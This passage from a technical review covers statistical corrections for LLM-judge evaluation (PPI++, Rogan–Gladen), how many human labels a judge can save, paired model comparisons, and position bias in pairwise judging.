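Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 human labels on average, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. They ran each setting 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals. For all the corrected estimators, the intervals contained the true rate in about 90% of runs or more. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

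They then used real human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The calibration set was a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels. The judges' J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

| Estimator | Mean width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient, maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 | Near 90% |
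| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |

This is strong evidence against Rogan–Gladen when the judge is weak and the calibration set is random, but it doesn't show that the judges helped. By the textbook formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone give a 90% interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than any of the corrected intervals.

### An interval for Rogan–Gladen

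Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its variance, and they provide a better interval for it. The calculation starts with the adjustment to the counts described earlier:

1. For TPR and FPR, add one success and one failure. In the example, TPR becomes 109/122 = 0.893 and FPR becomes 25/82 = 0.305.
2. For the judge-only set, add about 1.92 of each (half of 1.96²).
3. Recalculate θ and J from the adjusted rates.

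The 95% interval is then

θ + d ± (1.96/J)·√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 ],

with the sample sizes increased to match the added counts. The small shift d corrects the centre of the interval:

d = 2 × 1.96² × [ θ·TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 − (1 − θ)·FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 ].

Here d is −0.6 points, and the interval runs from 45.4% to 64.0%, slightly wider than the unadjusted one. Lee and colleagues cut off any part of an interval below 0 or above 1.

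They also show how to divide a fixed number of human labels between true 1s and true 0s. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√(FPR/FNR).

An evaluator can label about ten outputs of each kind to get rough values for FPR and FNR, then use the formula to allocate the remaining labels. In the example, the ratio is 0.587 × √3, or about 1.02, so an equal split is nearly ideal.

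The formula works less well when 1s are rare, because it uses the judge's rate p in place of the true rate. In the earlier example with a 5% failure rate, it allocates about 350 of the 400 labels to passes and 50 to failures. This gives a standard error of 1.37 points, compared with 1.76 for an equal split. The random sample of 380 passes and 20 failures had a slightly lower standard error, 1.35 points, and did not require searching for extra failures.

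In simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates tested, which ranged from 0 to 1. Each result came from 10,000 runs.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate win rates for six older models on Chatbot Arena, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, and the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. With only 100 splits, the coverage figures have a margin of error of up to about four points. The intervals were much narrower than the Rogan–Gladen intervals in Chen and colleagues' test, probably because the older models differed more in quality and the calibration sets were larger.

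Rogan–Gladen also extends to more than two labels. The evaluator replaces TPR and FPR with a table showing how often the judge gives each label for each true label, and inverts it as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers rated on a six-point scale by a judge biased towards the middle of the scale. On average, the judge rated 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. Each extra label adds error rates to estimate, so this approach needs many more human-labelled examples.

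### When the calibration set has a different true rate

Lee and colleagues' main reply to the case for PPI is that the calibration set often has a different true rate from the outputs under evaluation. Evaluators may collect it in advance, or choose it to study the judge's errors. If TPR and FPR are the same in both sets, the expected value of each estimator is

θ_cal + λ·J·(θ − θ_cal),

where θ_cal is the true rate in the calibration set. The bias is therefore (1 − λJ)·(θ_cal − θ). It disappears when λ = 1/J, which is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

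The next table shows each method's average result when the model being scored is right half the time. The judge again has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so it marks 60% of the new answers as correct. The judge-only set is very large.

| Share correct in the calibration set | Human-only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
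| 75% | 75% | 50% | 60% | 66% |

In the calibration set, where 75% of answers are correct, the judge's errors cancel out, so PPI estimates an average error of zero and leaves the raw score of 60% unchanged. PPI++ does worse because it gives the judge less weight and stays closer to the 75% that humans labeled correct. The efficient estimator is off by the same amount, because the chance that an approved answer is correct depends on how common correct answers are.

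Lee and colleagues simulated this same judge and found that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the calibration set's true rate varied from 25% to 75%. This is a good reason to use it with a calibration set balanced by true label. The case for using it with an old calibration set is weaker, because a change in the outputs may well change TPR and FPR too.

If the evaluator selected outputs by the judge's label instead, the averages μ remain valid but the uncorrected TPR and FPR do not. In the earlier example of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, people found about 30 failures in the first group and one in the second. The judge flagged 13.5% of all outputs, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01, or 4.9%, close to the true 5%. Putting the uncorrected TPR and FPR into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives about −50%.

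### Accepting some bias

In the 200-label example, maximum likelihood gives a true rate of 58.1%, a TPR of 0.888 and an FPR of 0.274. The estimated FPR is below the 0.30 seen in the calibration set because the judge approved fewer answers in the larger set, which makes a lower FPR more plausible.

The constrained version from Shen and colleagues, described earlier, would keep each rate within its 75% credible interval, which here is about 0.86 to 0.92 for TPR and about 0.25 to 0.36 for FPR. The maximum likelihood values are already within these intervals, so the constraint does not change the estimate. If the judge had approved only 58% of the 10,000 answers, the unconstrained FPR would be 0.235, below its interval. The constraint would then move the estimate from 55% towards the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 47%.

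The potential gain in precision is large if the evaluator knows a lot about the judge. Under Shen and colleagues' formulas, fixing TPR and FPR at their true values would reduce the standard error in the example from 2.7 to 0.8 points. However, if the fixed FPR were wrong by more than about 4 points, the added bias would outweigh the gain. The calibration set can't estimate FPR that precisely, because it has only 80 wrong answers, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Larger samples reduce variance but not the bias from a wrong fixed value, so this kind of constraint helps most when labels are scarce.

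Shen and colleagues' experiments showed smaller gains because they used ranges instead of exact values. The method reduced mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by about 9%, which an evaluator could match with 10% more human labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error more, by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and just over 30% on SafeRLHF. Because the theory does not cover these ranges, the method is better suited to tracking a score during development than to reporting a 95% interval.

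### Stratified and Bayesian versions

Grouping outputs can also reduce variance without adding bias. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide outputs into groups (strata), apply PPI++ within each group with its own λ, and average the results, weighted by group size. They prove that if human labels are allocated in proportion to group size, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of ordinary PPI++, and is lower unless the average true label and the average judge label are each the same in every group.

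On summaries from the Seahorse dataset, PPI++ intervals were up to about 10% narrower than human-only intervals, and the stratified intervals were up to about 20% narrower. The judge gave probability scores, which the researchers split into ten groups. A yes/no label gives only two groups, and PPI++ already uses all the information in it, so stratifying can narrow the intervals further only if the groups are based on other information, such as the judge's confidence or the topic.

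In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) replace the normal-curve formula with simulation. For a yes/no judge, they draw many plausible values for the judge's rate and for the two averages μ, calculate the score for each draw, and take the middle 95% of results as the interval. They also apply this to groups of outputs. With 300 human labels on four tasks, using five groups gave intervals 7% to 29% narrower than those from human labels alone.

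The confidence intervals had at least 95% coverage for nearly every method. The exceptions were methods that fitted a decision tree to form the groups and also searched for the best number of groups on the same labels. Their coverage fell to between 86% and 92%, so evaluators should fix the groups in advance. With only about 100 labels, splitting the data into five groups did no better than ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), because each group contained too few human labels.

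### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on how the evaluator selected the outputs for human labelling.

| Human-labelled outputs | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the outputs being scored | PPI++ |
| Random sample, with ratings or confidence scores from the judge | Stratified PPI++, with groups fixed in advance |
| Random sample, but very few labels or very few 1s or 0s | Human-only rate with an exact interval |
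| Balanced by true label, or from a set with a different true rate but the same TPR and FPR | Rogan–Gladen with Lee and colleagues' interval |
| Selected by the judge's label | Average true label for each judge label, weighted by how often the judge gives it |

Before using PPI++, the evaluator should compare the judge's rates on the two sets, which requires no extra labels. In the 200-label example, the rates are 66% and 63%, and the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A gap of more than about 7 points would suggest that the calibration set is not a random sample of the same outputs. In that case, the evaluator should find out how the sets differ, and use Rogan–Gladen only if there is good reason to think TPR and FPR are the same in both. Otherwise, people need to label a new random sample.

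## How many human labels a judge can save

Before any estimate exists, an evaluator has to choose how many outputs people will label. The calculation starts from the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### Planning the number of human labels

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's accuracy differs from a fixed target of 60%, and differences under 5 points do not matter. The developer chooses a two-sided test with α = 5% and wants 80% power if the true difference is 5 points. With human labels alone, the required number is about

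m = θ(1 − θ)·(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference that matters, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Here the answer is 0.24 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or 754 labels. Halving Δ to 2.5 points would take four times as many. An evaluator with no idea of θ can use 0.5, which gives the largest variance.

With a judge and PPI++, the variance from the last section can be rearranged as

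θ(1 − θ)·(1 − ρ²)/m + θ(1 − θ)·ρ²/(n + m),

where ρ is again the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. More judge labels shrink only the last term. Once that term is small, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set, and only people can reduce it.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* sets this variance equal to Δ²/(z_α + z_β)² and solves for m. For the earlier judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, ρ² is 0.385 at a true accuracy of 60%, and the developer's plan becomes:

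| Judge labels (n) | Human labels needed (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 754 |
| 1,000 | 569 |
| 2,000 | 524 |
| 10,000 | 477 |
| 100,000 | 465 |
| Unlimited | 464 |

Yang and colleagues reported prices that work out to about two cents per judge label and $2.50 to $3.75 per human-graded answer. At those prices, going from 10,000 to 100,000 judge labels would cost about $1,750 and save $30 to $45 of human grading.

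In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) derives the same formula by treating outputs without human labels as missing data. Kim objects to the common practice of collecting human ratings to validate a judge and then leaving them out of the final analysis. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, people need to rate only 65, and no number of judge ratings brings this below 60. A weak judge saves few human ratings. When ρ² is 0.1 and a study would need 100 human ratings without a judge, people still need to rate 95 outputs if the judge rates 200, and 92 if the judge rates 400.

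The difficulty is that ρ² has to come from somewhere before the study starts. An evaluator who has rough values for the true rate, TPR and FPR can calculate it:

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)).

The alternative is to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, but a small pilot gives a poor estimate. With 50 human labels and a true ρ² of 0.385, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The developer would need about 600 labels if ρ² were 0.2 and about 300 if it were 0.6. Planning with a value near the low end requires some extra labels but protects the study's power.

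### What each human label is worth

With unlimited judge labels, the variance of the PPI++ estimate falls to θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m, compared with θ(1 − θ)/m for an estimate from the human labels alone. Combining m human labels with a judge therefore gives the same precision as m/(1 − ρ²) human labels without one, a number called the effective sample size. If ρ² is 0.5, the effective sample size is 2m.

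A judge's ρ² depends on how common the property is, even when the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The table shows what 100 human labels are worth with each of two judges that have a TPR of 0.9.

| True failure rate | FPR of 0.05 | FPR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 363 | 496 |
| 20% | 306 | 589 |
| 5% | 169 | 371 |
| 1% | 115 | 173 |

When only 1% of outputs are failures, most of either judge's flags are false alarms, so a flag is weak evidence that an output failed. Safety evaluations need the most labels when failures are this rare.

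Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. For yes/no labels, these values correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The thresholds come from simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items. At a ρ² of 0.4, each human label counted as 1.57 labels on average and 1.36 in the worst case. At a ρ² of 0.2, each counted as only 1.06 in the worst case. Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition.

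The corrected tests are valid at any ρ², so these thresholds only help decide whether a judge is worth using. That decision also depends on prices. A ρ² of 0.2 saves up to a fifth of the labels, which is trivial in a study with 50 labels but may be worthwhile if medical specialists would otherwise grade 5,000 answers.

With very few labels, PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone, because it estimates the judge's weight from those same labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates the exact error of PPI++ in finite samples and finds that, for normally distributed data, it helps only if ρ is at least 1/√(m − 2). With 30 labels, ρ² must therefore be at least about 0.04. Any judge that meets Arawjo's lower threshold is well above this minimum, but the minimum may not apply to yes/no labels for a rare failure, which are far from normally distributed.

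### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for yes/no labels, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with its best weight, so a different formula cannot improve on the factor 1 − ρ². They also show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, which means no unbiased estimator can then save more than half the human labels.

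Here a label of 1 means success, so θ is the model's success rate. Let A be the share of outputs on which the judge's label matches the true one. The theorem states that if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ θ, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. It rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are yes/no, and people label a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the labels, without modelling how scores depend on the content of the prompt.
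- Grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. The mathematics does not need this, but without it there is little reason to expect A to be below θ for a strong new model.

If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and the judge mislabels at least 5% of all the answers, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the model's. The judge's labels then cannot account for most of the variation in the true labels.

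The proof has two parts. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have, gives exactly the variance of PPI++. Dorner and colleagues then search for the judge with the highest ρ² among those the premise allows. For given values of A and θ, they show that the maximum must occur where the judge's specificity is either 0 or 1. A specificity of 0 gives a ρ² of at most 1/9. A specificity of 1 describes a judge that never approves a wrong answer, and its ρ² is highest when A equals θ, where

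ρ² = 1 − 1/(2θ).

Under the premise, a judge can save at most 37.5% of the labels for a model that is right 80% of the time. This maximum approaches one half only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge saves any labels. Suppose a model is right 97.5% of the time, and a judge approves a random 97.5% of its answers without reading them. The judge agrees with the true labels 95% of the time and its score has no bias, but ρ is 0, so it saves no labels. Youden's J is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J for any judge that beats chance, and in their data ρ² was usually close to the lower bound. This probably explains why the weak judges in Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test did not narrow the intervals.

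Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest share of human labels a judge could save on three benchmarks, using judges and models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The saving was less than half in every case except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was less than half for all six models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was less than half even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

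Two refinements helped only a little. Replacing yes/no labels with the probability that the judge assigned to each answer increased the saving, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating each MMLU subject separately let some judges beat the limit in a few subjects, and Claude did so in 6 of the 57 when judging GPT-4.

### Judges that escape the limit

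The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is between 0 and 1, it can make each human label worth at most 2/ε labels. For a judge with half the model's error rate, the limit is four.

The premise may not hold when a newer judge grades an older or cheaper model, which is what many developers need. A judge has no such advantage over a model released the same month, so the premise then depends on whether grading is easier than answering. A judge given the correct answer only has to compare two texts, so on hard questions it could easily make far fewer mistakes than the model. This is a good reason to expect larger savings from reference answers, but Dorner and colleagues did not test it. Reference answers also don't help with questions that have no single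 correct answer, as in most safety evaluations.

A judge whose accuracy is far above the model's win rate may still not save many human labels. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons and the judge picks the human choice 82% of the time, whichever model won. Then ρ² is only 0.41. To halve the number of human labels needed at that win rate, the judge would have to match the human choice more than 85.4% of the time, which is more often than the experts on MT-Bench agreed with one another.

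When failures are rare, whether the limit applies has little to do with which model is more capable. A model that fails 5% of the time succeeds on 95% of outputs, so a judge must label more than 95% of them correctly for the limit not to apply. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 is right 94.75% of the time, which is slightly too low. With an FPR of 0.01, it is right 98.55% of the time, and each human label counts as much as 3.7 would without the judge. If the model's failure rate then drops to 1%, the same judge is right on 98.9% of outputs, below the model's 99%, so the limit applies again.

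### When a misclassification correction beats human labels alone

PPI++ gains something from any judge with some correlation, at least in large samples. Methods built on TPR and FPR can lose precision compared with ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimator has a lower variance than the human-only rate, given the same m human labels and unlimited judge labels. For large m, the condition is

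J²·θ(1 − θ) ≥ (1 − θ)·FPR(1 − FPR) + θ·TPR(1 − TPR).

The left-hand side is the part of the variance of the judge's labels that the true labels explain, and the right-hand side is the part they do not, so the condition is the same as ρ² ≥ 0.5. The ratio of the two variances is (1 − ρ²)/ρ². Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, the Rogan–Gladen estimator cannot beat an estimate from its human calibration labels alone. This comparison assumes a random calibration set.

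For judges whose TPR equals their specificity, the condition holds over these ranges:

| TPR and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B, an older model. None of them met the condition at any win rate, though stronger judges such as Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini, which failed on Chatbot Arena, did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, when the target was GPT-4's win rate. A judge's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether it will meet the condition. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in results to task difficulty.

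Feng and colleagues give the matching condition for certification. With many human and judge labels, their noisy test has more power than a test on the human labels alone if and only if

J² > [ τ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − τ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ) ] / (θ(1 − θ)).

If the model's failure rate θ equals the limit τ, this condition is the same as Lee and colleagues'. If θ is below τ, the condition gives more weight to errors in TPR, because the test weights TPR by τ while the calibration set contains failures only at the lower rate θ. With a limit of 10% and a failure rate of 5%, uncertainty about TPR counts four times as much as it does in the estimate of θ. The noisy test therefore requires a better judge to be worth using on a very safe model.

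### The 400-label example with two judges

The earlier certification example had a failure rate of 5%, a limit of 10%, 400 human labels and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The table compares that judge with one whose FPR is 0.01. The power figures assume 10,000 judge labels, and the other rows assume an unlimited number.

| | Human labels only | FPR of 0.05 | FPR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
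| ρ² | – | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Variance of Rogan–Gladen, relative to human-only | 1 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| What 400 labels are worth with Rogan–Gladen | 400 | 275 | 1,080 |
| What 400 labels are worth with PPI++ | 400 | 675 | 1,480 |
| Power of the noisy test | 0.99 | 0.96 | Over 0.999 |
| Human labels for 95% power with the noisy test | 290 | 350 | 145 |

(The human-only column gives the power of an ordinary test on the 400 labels, using the normal approximation. The exact binomial test has a power of about 0.98.)

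With an FPR of 0.05, whether the judge helps depends on the method. Using Rogan–Gladen is equivalent to losing 125 of the 400 human labels, while using PPI++ is equivalent to adding 275. The noisy test is also less powerful than counting the failures that people found. False alarms make up more than half of this judge's flags, and lowering the FPR to 0.01 removes four-fifths of them, so Rogan–Gladen and the noisy test both become better than using the human labels alone.

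The switch happens at an FPR of about 3.4% for the Rogan–Gladen estimator and about 2.2% for the noisy test. An evaluator may not be able to tell whether a judge's FPR is above or below these values. If the judge raises 19 false alarms on 380 passes, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 3% to 8%. PPI++ is then the safer choice, because it can benefit from a good judge without losing much if the judge is mediocre.

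People would find only about seven failures among the 145 labels in the last row. That is very few for estimating a TPR, so an evaluator should simulate the test's error rates before relying on a sample that small.

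## Comparing two models

To choose between two models, an evaluator needs to know the difference between their true rates, θ_A − θ_B. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can often measure this difference more precisely than either rate alone. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the estimated difference can be wrong and can even have the wrong sign.

### Pairing answers to the same prompts

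When people label both answers to a prompt, the prompt contributes a difference of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy. Its variance is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)] / n,

so pairing helps whenever the models tend to find the same prompts easy or hard. Current advice to analyse benchmarks this way largely goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

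In an earlier example, models A and B scored 80% and 78% on 200 answers each, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −6 to +10 points. Suppose both models had answered the same 200 questions, with 12 that only A got right and 8 that only B got right. The interval then runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points.

If the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation. A correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a cut of one third, which is an arithmetic slip. The example's requirement of 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference should be 727.)

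McNemar's test applies the same idea to yes/no labels. It ignores prompts on which both models are right or both are wrong, and tests whether each model is equally likely to be the one that is right on the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses the exact version, a two-sided binomial test with probability 0.5. A split of 12 to 8 gives a p-value of 0.50, and 15 to 5 gives 0.041. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.027 for 15 to 5. The choice of version rarely changes whether a difference is significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four methods to seven pairs of models within two points of each other. The methods agreed on six pairs, and on the seventh the p-values fell on either side of 5%, at 0.049 and 0.054.

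All of these versions assume that prompts are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, and multilingual benchmarks break it because they include many translations of one question. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. On DROP, a set of 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the benchmark was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The same calculation works on per-prompt differences between the two models.

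### Why the judge's errors may not cancel

If people label nothing and the judge grades both models, the expected difference in its rates is

p_A − p_B = J_A·(θ_A − θ_B) + θ_B·(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − θ_B)·(FPR_A − FPR_B).

When TPR and FPR are the same for both models, only the first term remains. The judged gap then has the right sign but is too small, and it is zero when the models are equally good. A test for any difference keeps its Type I error rate but loses power.

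A judge can score two equally accurate models differently if its error rates differ between them. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, but accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. On average, it will accept 69% of A's answers and 75% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
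| Judge's rate | 0.69 | 0.75 | 6.0 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 0.70 | 0.786 | 8.6 points |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 0.58 | 0.70 | 12.0 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

With 5,000 outputs from each model, the false gap is about 6.7 standard errors. Pairing the outputs by prompt raises this to 7.4 if both models are right on 60% of prompts, each is the only one right on another 10%, and the judge's errors on the two answers are independent.

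Adding more judge labels makes the wrong conclusion more likely. A two-sided test at α = 5% that treats the two models' outputs as separate samples finds a difference 16% of the time with 100 outputs per model, 56% with 500, 85% with 1,000 and almost always with 5,000.

The choice of judge can affect whether a difference between two models is statistically significant. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two research agents, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, on 65 questions. Gemini Deep Research led by 0.073 (p = 0.003) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 0.039 (p = 0.219) with Gemini 3 Flash. The confidence intervals for the two leads overlap heavily, so the judges may not disagree, but a developer using the usual 0.05 threshold would have found a significant lead only with Claude as the judge.

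### Sharing one correction between two models

If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the Rogan–Gladen estimator can correct both models' scores with the TPR and FPR estimated on one model's outputs, which saves human labels. James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines what happens when the errors also depend on the model.

When both models' scores are corrected with the same error rates, the FPR cancels and the corrected gap is the judge's gap divided by J. This enlarges the gap but cannot fix a wrong sign. PPI++ has the same limitation, because when the labels come from another model, only the Rogan–Gladen weight of 1/J removes its bias.

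If an evaluator corrects A with B's error rates, the bias in A's estimate is

[θ_A·(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − θ_A)·(FPR_A − FPR_B)] / J_B.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model and ΔJ, the difference between the two, before trusting a comparison. Both need confidence intervals. In simulations with a true gap of 5 points and a J of 0.3 for the first model, the bias of the shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily with ΔJ. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the correction had more bias and worse coverage than raw judge labels. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept close to 95% coverage throughout.

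Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key supplies the true labels. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler used one third of the questions for calibration. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction and PPI++ used the same total number of true labels.

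| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw judge labels | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
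| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. Both judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers (98% to 99%) but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The diagnostics clearly indicated a problem. J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 and 0.18, and ΔJ was −0.29 and −0.35, with intervals for ΔJ well below zero. Applying Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

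PPI++ got the sign of the gap right in biology but overestimated its size. Fiedler also ran it with twice as many labels, and three of the four intervals, one for each combination of judge and label count, missed the true value. All four came from the same random split of the questions. With J this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the true labels in the calibration set, so a single unrepresentative set probably caused all three misses.

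The maths results are more worrying, because the diagnostics looked fair. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet the shared correction made Gemma 3 appear to lose with high confidence when the two models were nearly tied. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimated TPR was 0.878 for Gemma 3 and 0.919 for Qwen, a difference within sampling error. By the bias formula, this 4-point difference in TPR accounts for about 4.5 of the 6 points of error in the gap between the models.

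ΔJ can also miss judge errors that bias the comparison. If TPR and FPR are both higher for one model, the differences cancel in J but add up in the bias. This happened in engineering, where Mistral Large accepted both right and wrong answers more often from Gemma 3 than from Qwen. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the difference in FPR ran from 0.07 to 0.25. The shared correction gave a gap of +20.8 points, when the true gap was +1.2. Evaluators should therefore also compare TPR and FPR separately.

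A correct raw gap does not show that the judge scores each model accurately either. In law, Mistral Large estimated the gap at +2.5 points, almost exactly the true +2.6, but rated both models about 39 points too high.

Fiedler's judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, which probably made grading harder than usual. Judges that see the final answer may have a higher J, in which case the same difference in error rates would distort the comparison less. But checking whether the error rates are equal requires true labels for both models, which sharing was meant to avoid. Sharing saves labels only if later comparisons can reuse the result of that check.

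### Preference judging and the order of answers

In pairwise grading, Chen and colleagues treat the human win rate as an ordinary rate θ. Comparing the two models then means testing whether θ differs from 0.5. Each human label compares both models, so one random calibration set is enough to correct the judge's win rate with PPI++. Calibrating with labels from a different pair of models would bring back the problems of shared calibration.

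Position bias can produce a false winner if one model's answer always comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges from 2024 and 2025 compared summaries of 200 news articles in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. In the worst case, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in 75.6% of its verdicts. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article, so moving the article from the start of the prompt to the end could reverse the bias.

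Newer judges still show position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of the 795 pairs where it picked the same slot twice, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long answers. Norman and colleagues expected three reasoning judges to have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

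A judge can have little average position bias and still change many of its verdicts when the two answers swap places. GPT-OSS-120b, one of Zarei and colleagues' judges, chose the first slot in both orders for 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for 12.3%. Its net bias was only half a percentage point, but nearly a quarter of its verdicts depended on the order.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the two verdicts, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does. If the verdict reverses with the order, the pair counts as half a win for each model. Averaging cancels the advantage of appearing in a particular position, but it doesn't recover the information lost on reversed pairs. For example, if half the pairs reverse and A wins 60% of the rest, the averaged win rate is 55%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026)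 found position bias, which causes these reversals, mostly on pairs of similar quality. Such pairs are likely to make up much of a comparison between two good models.

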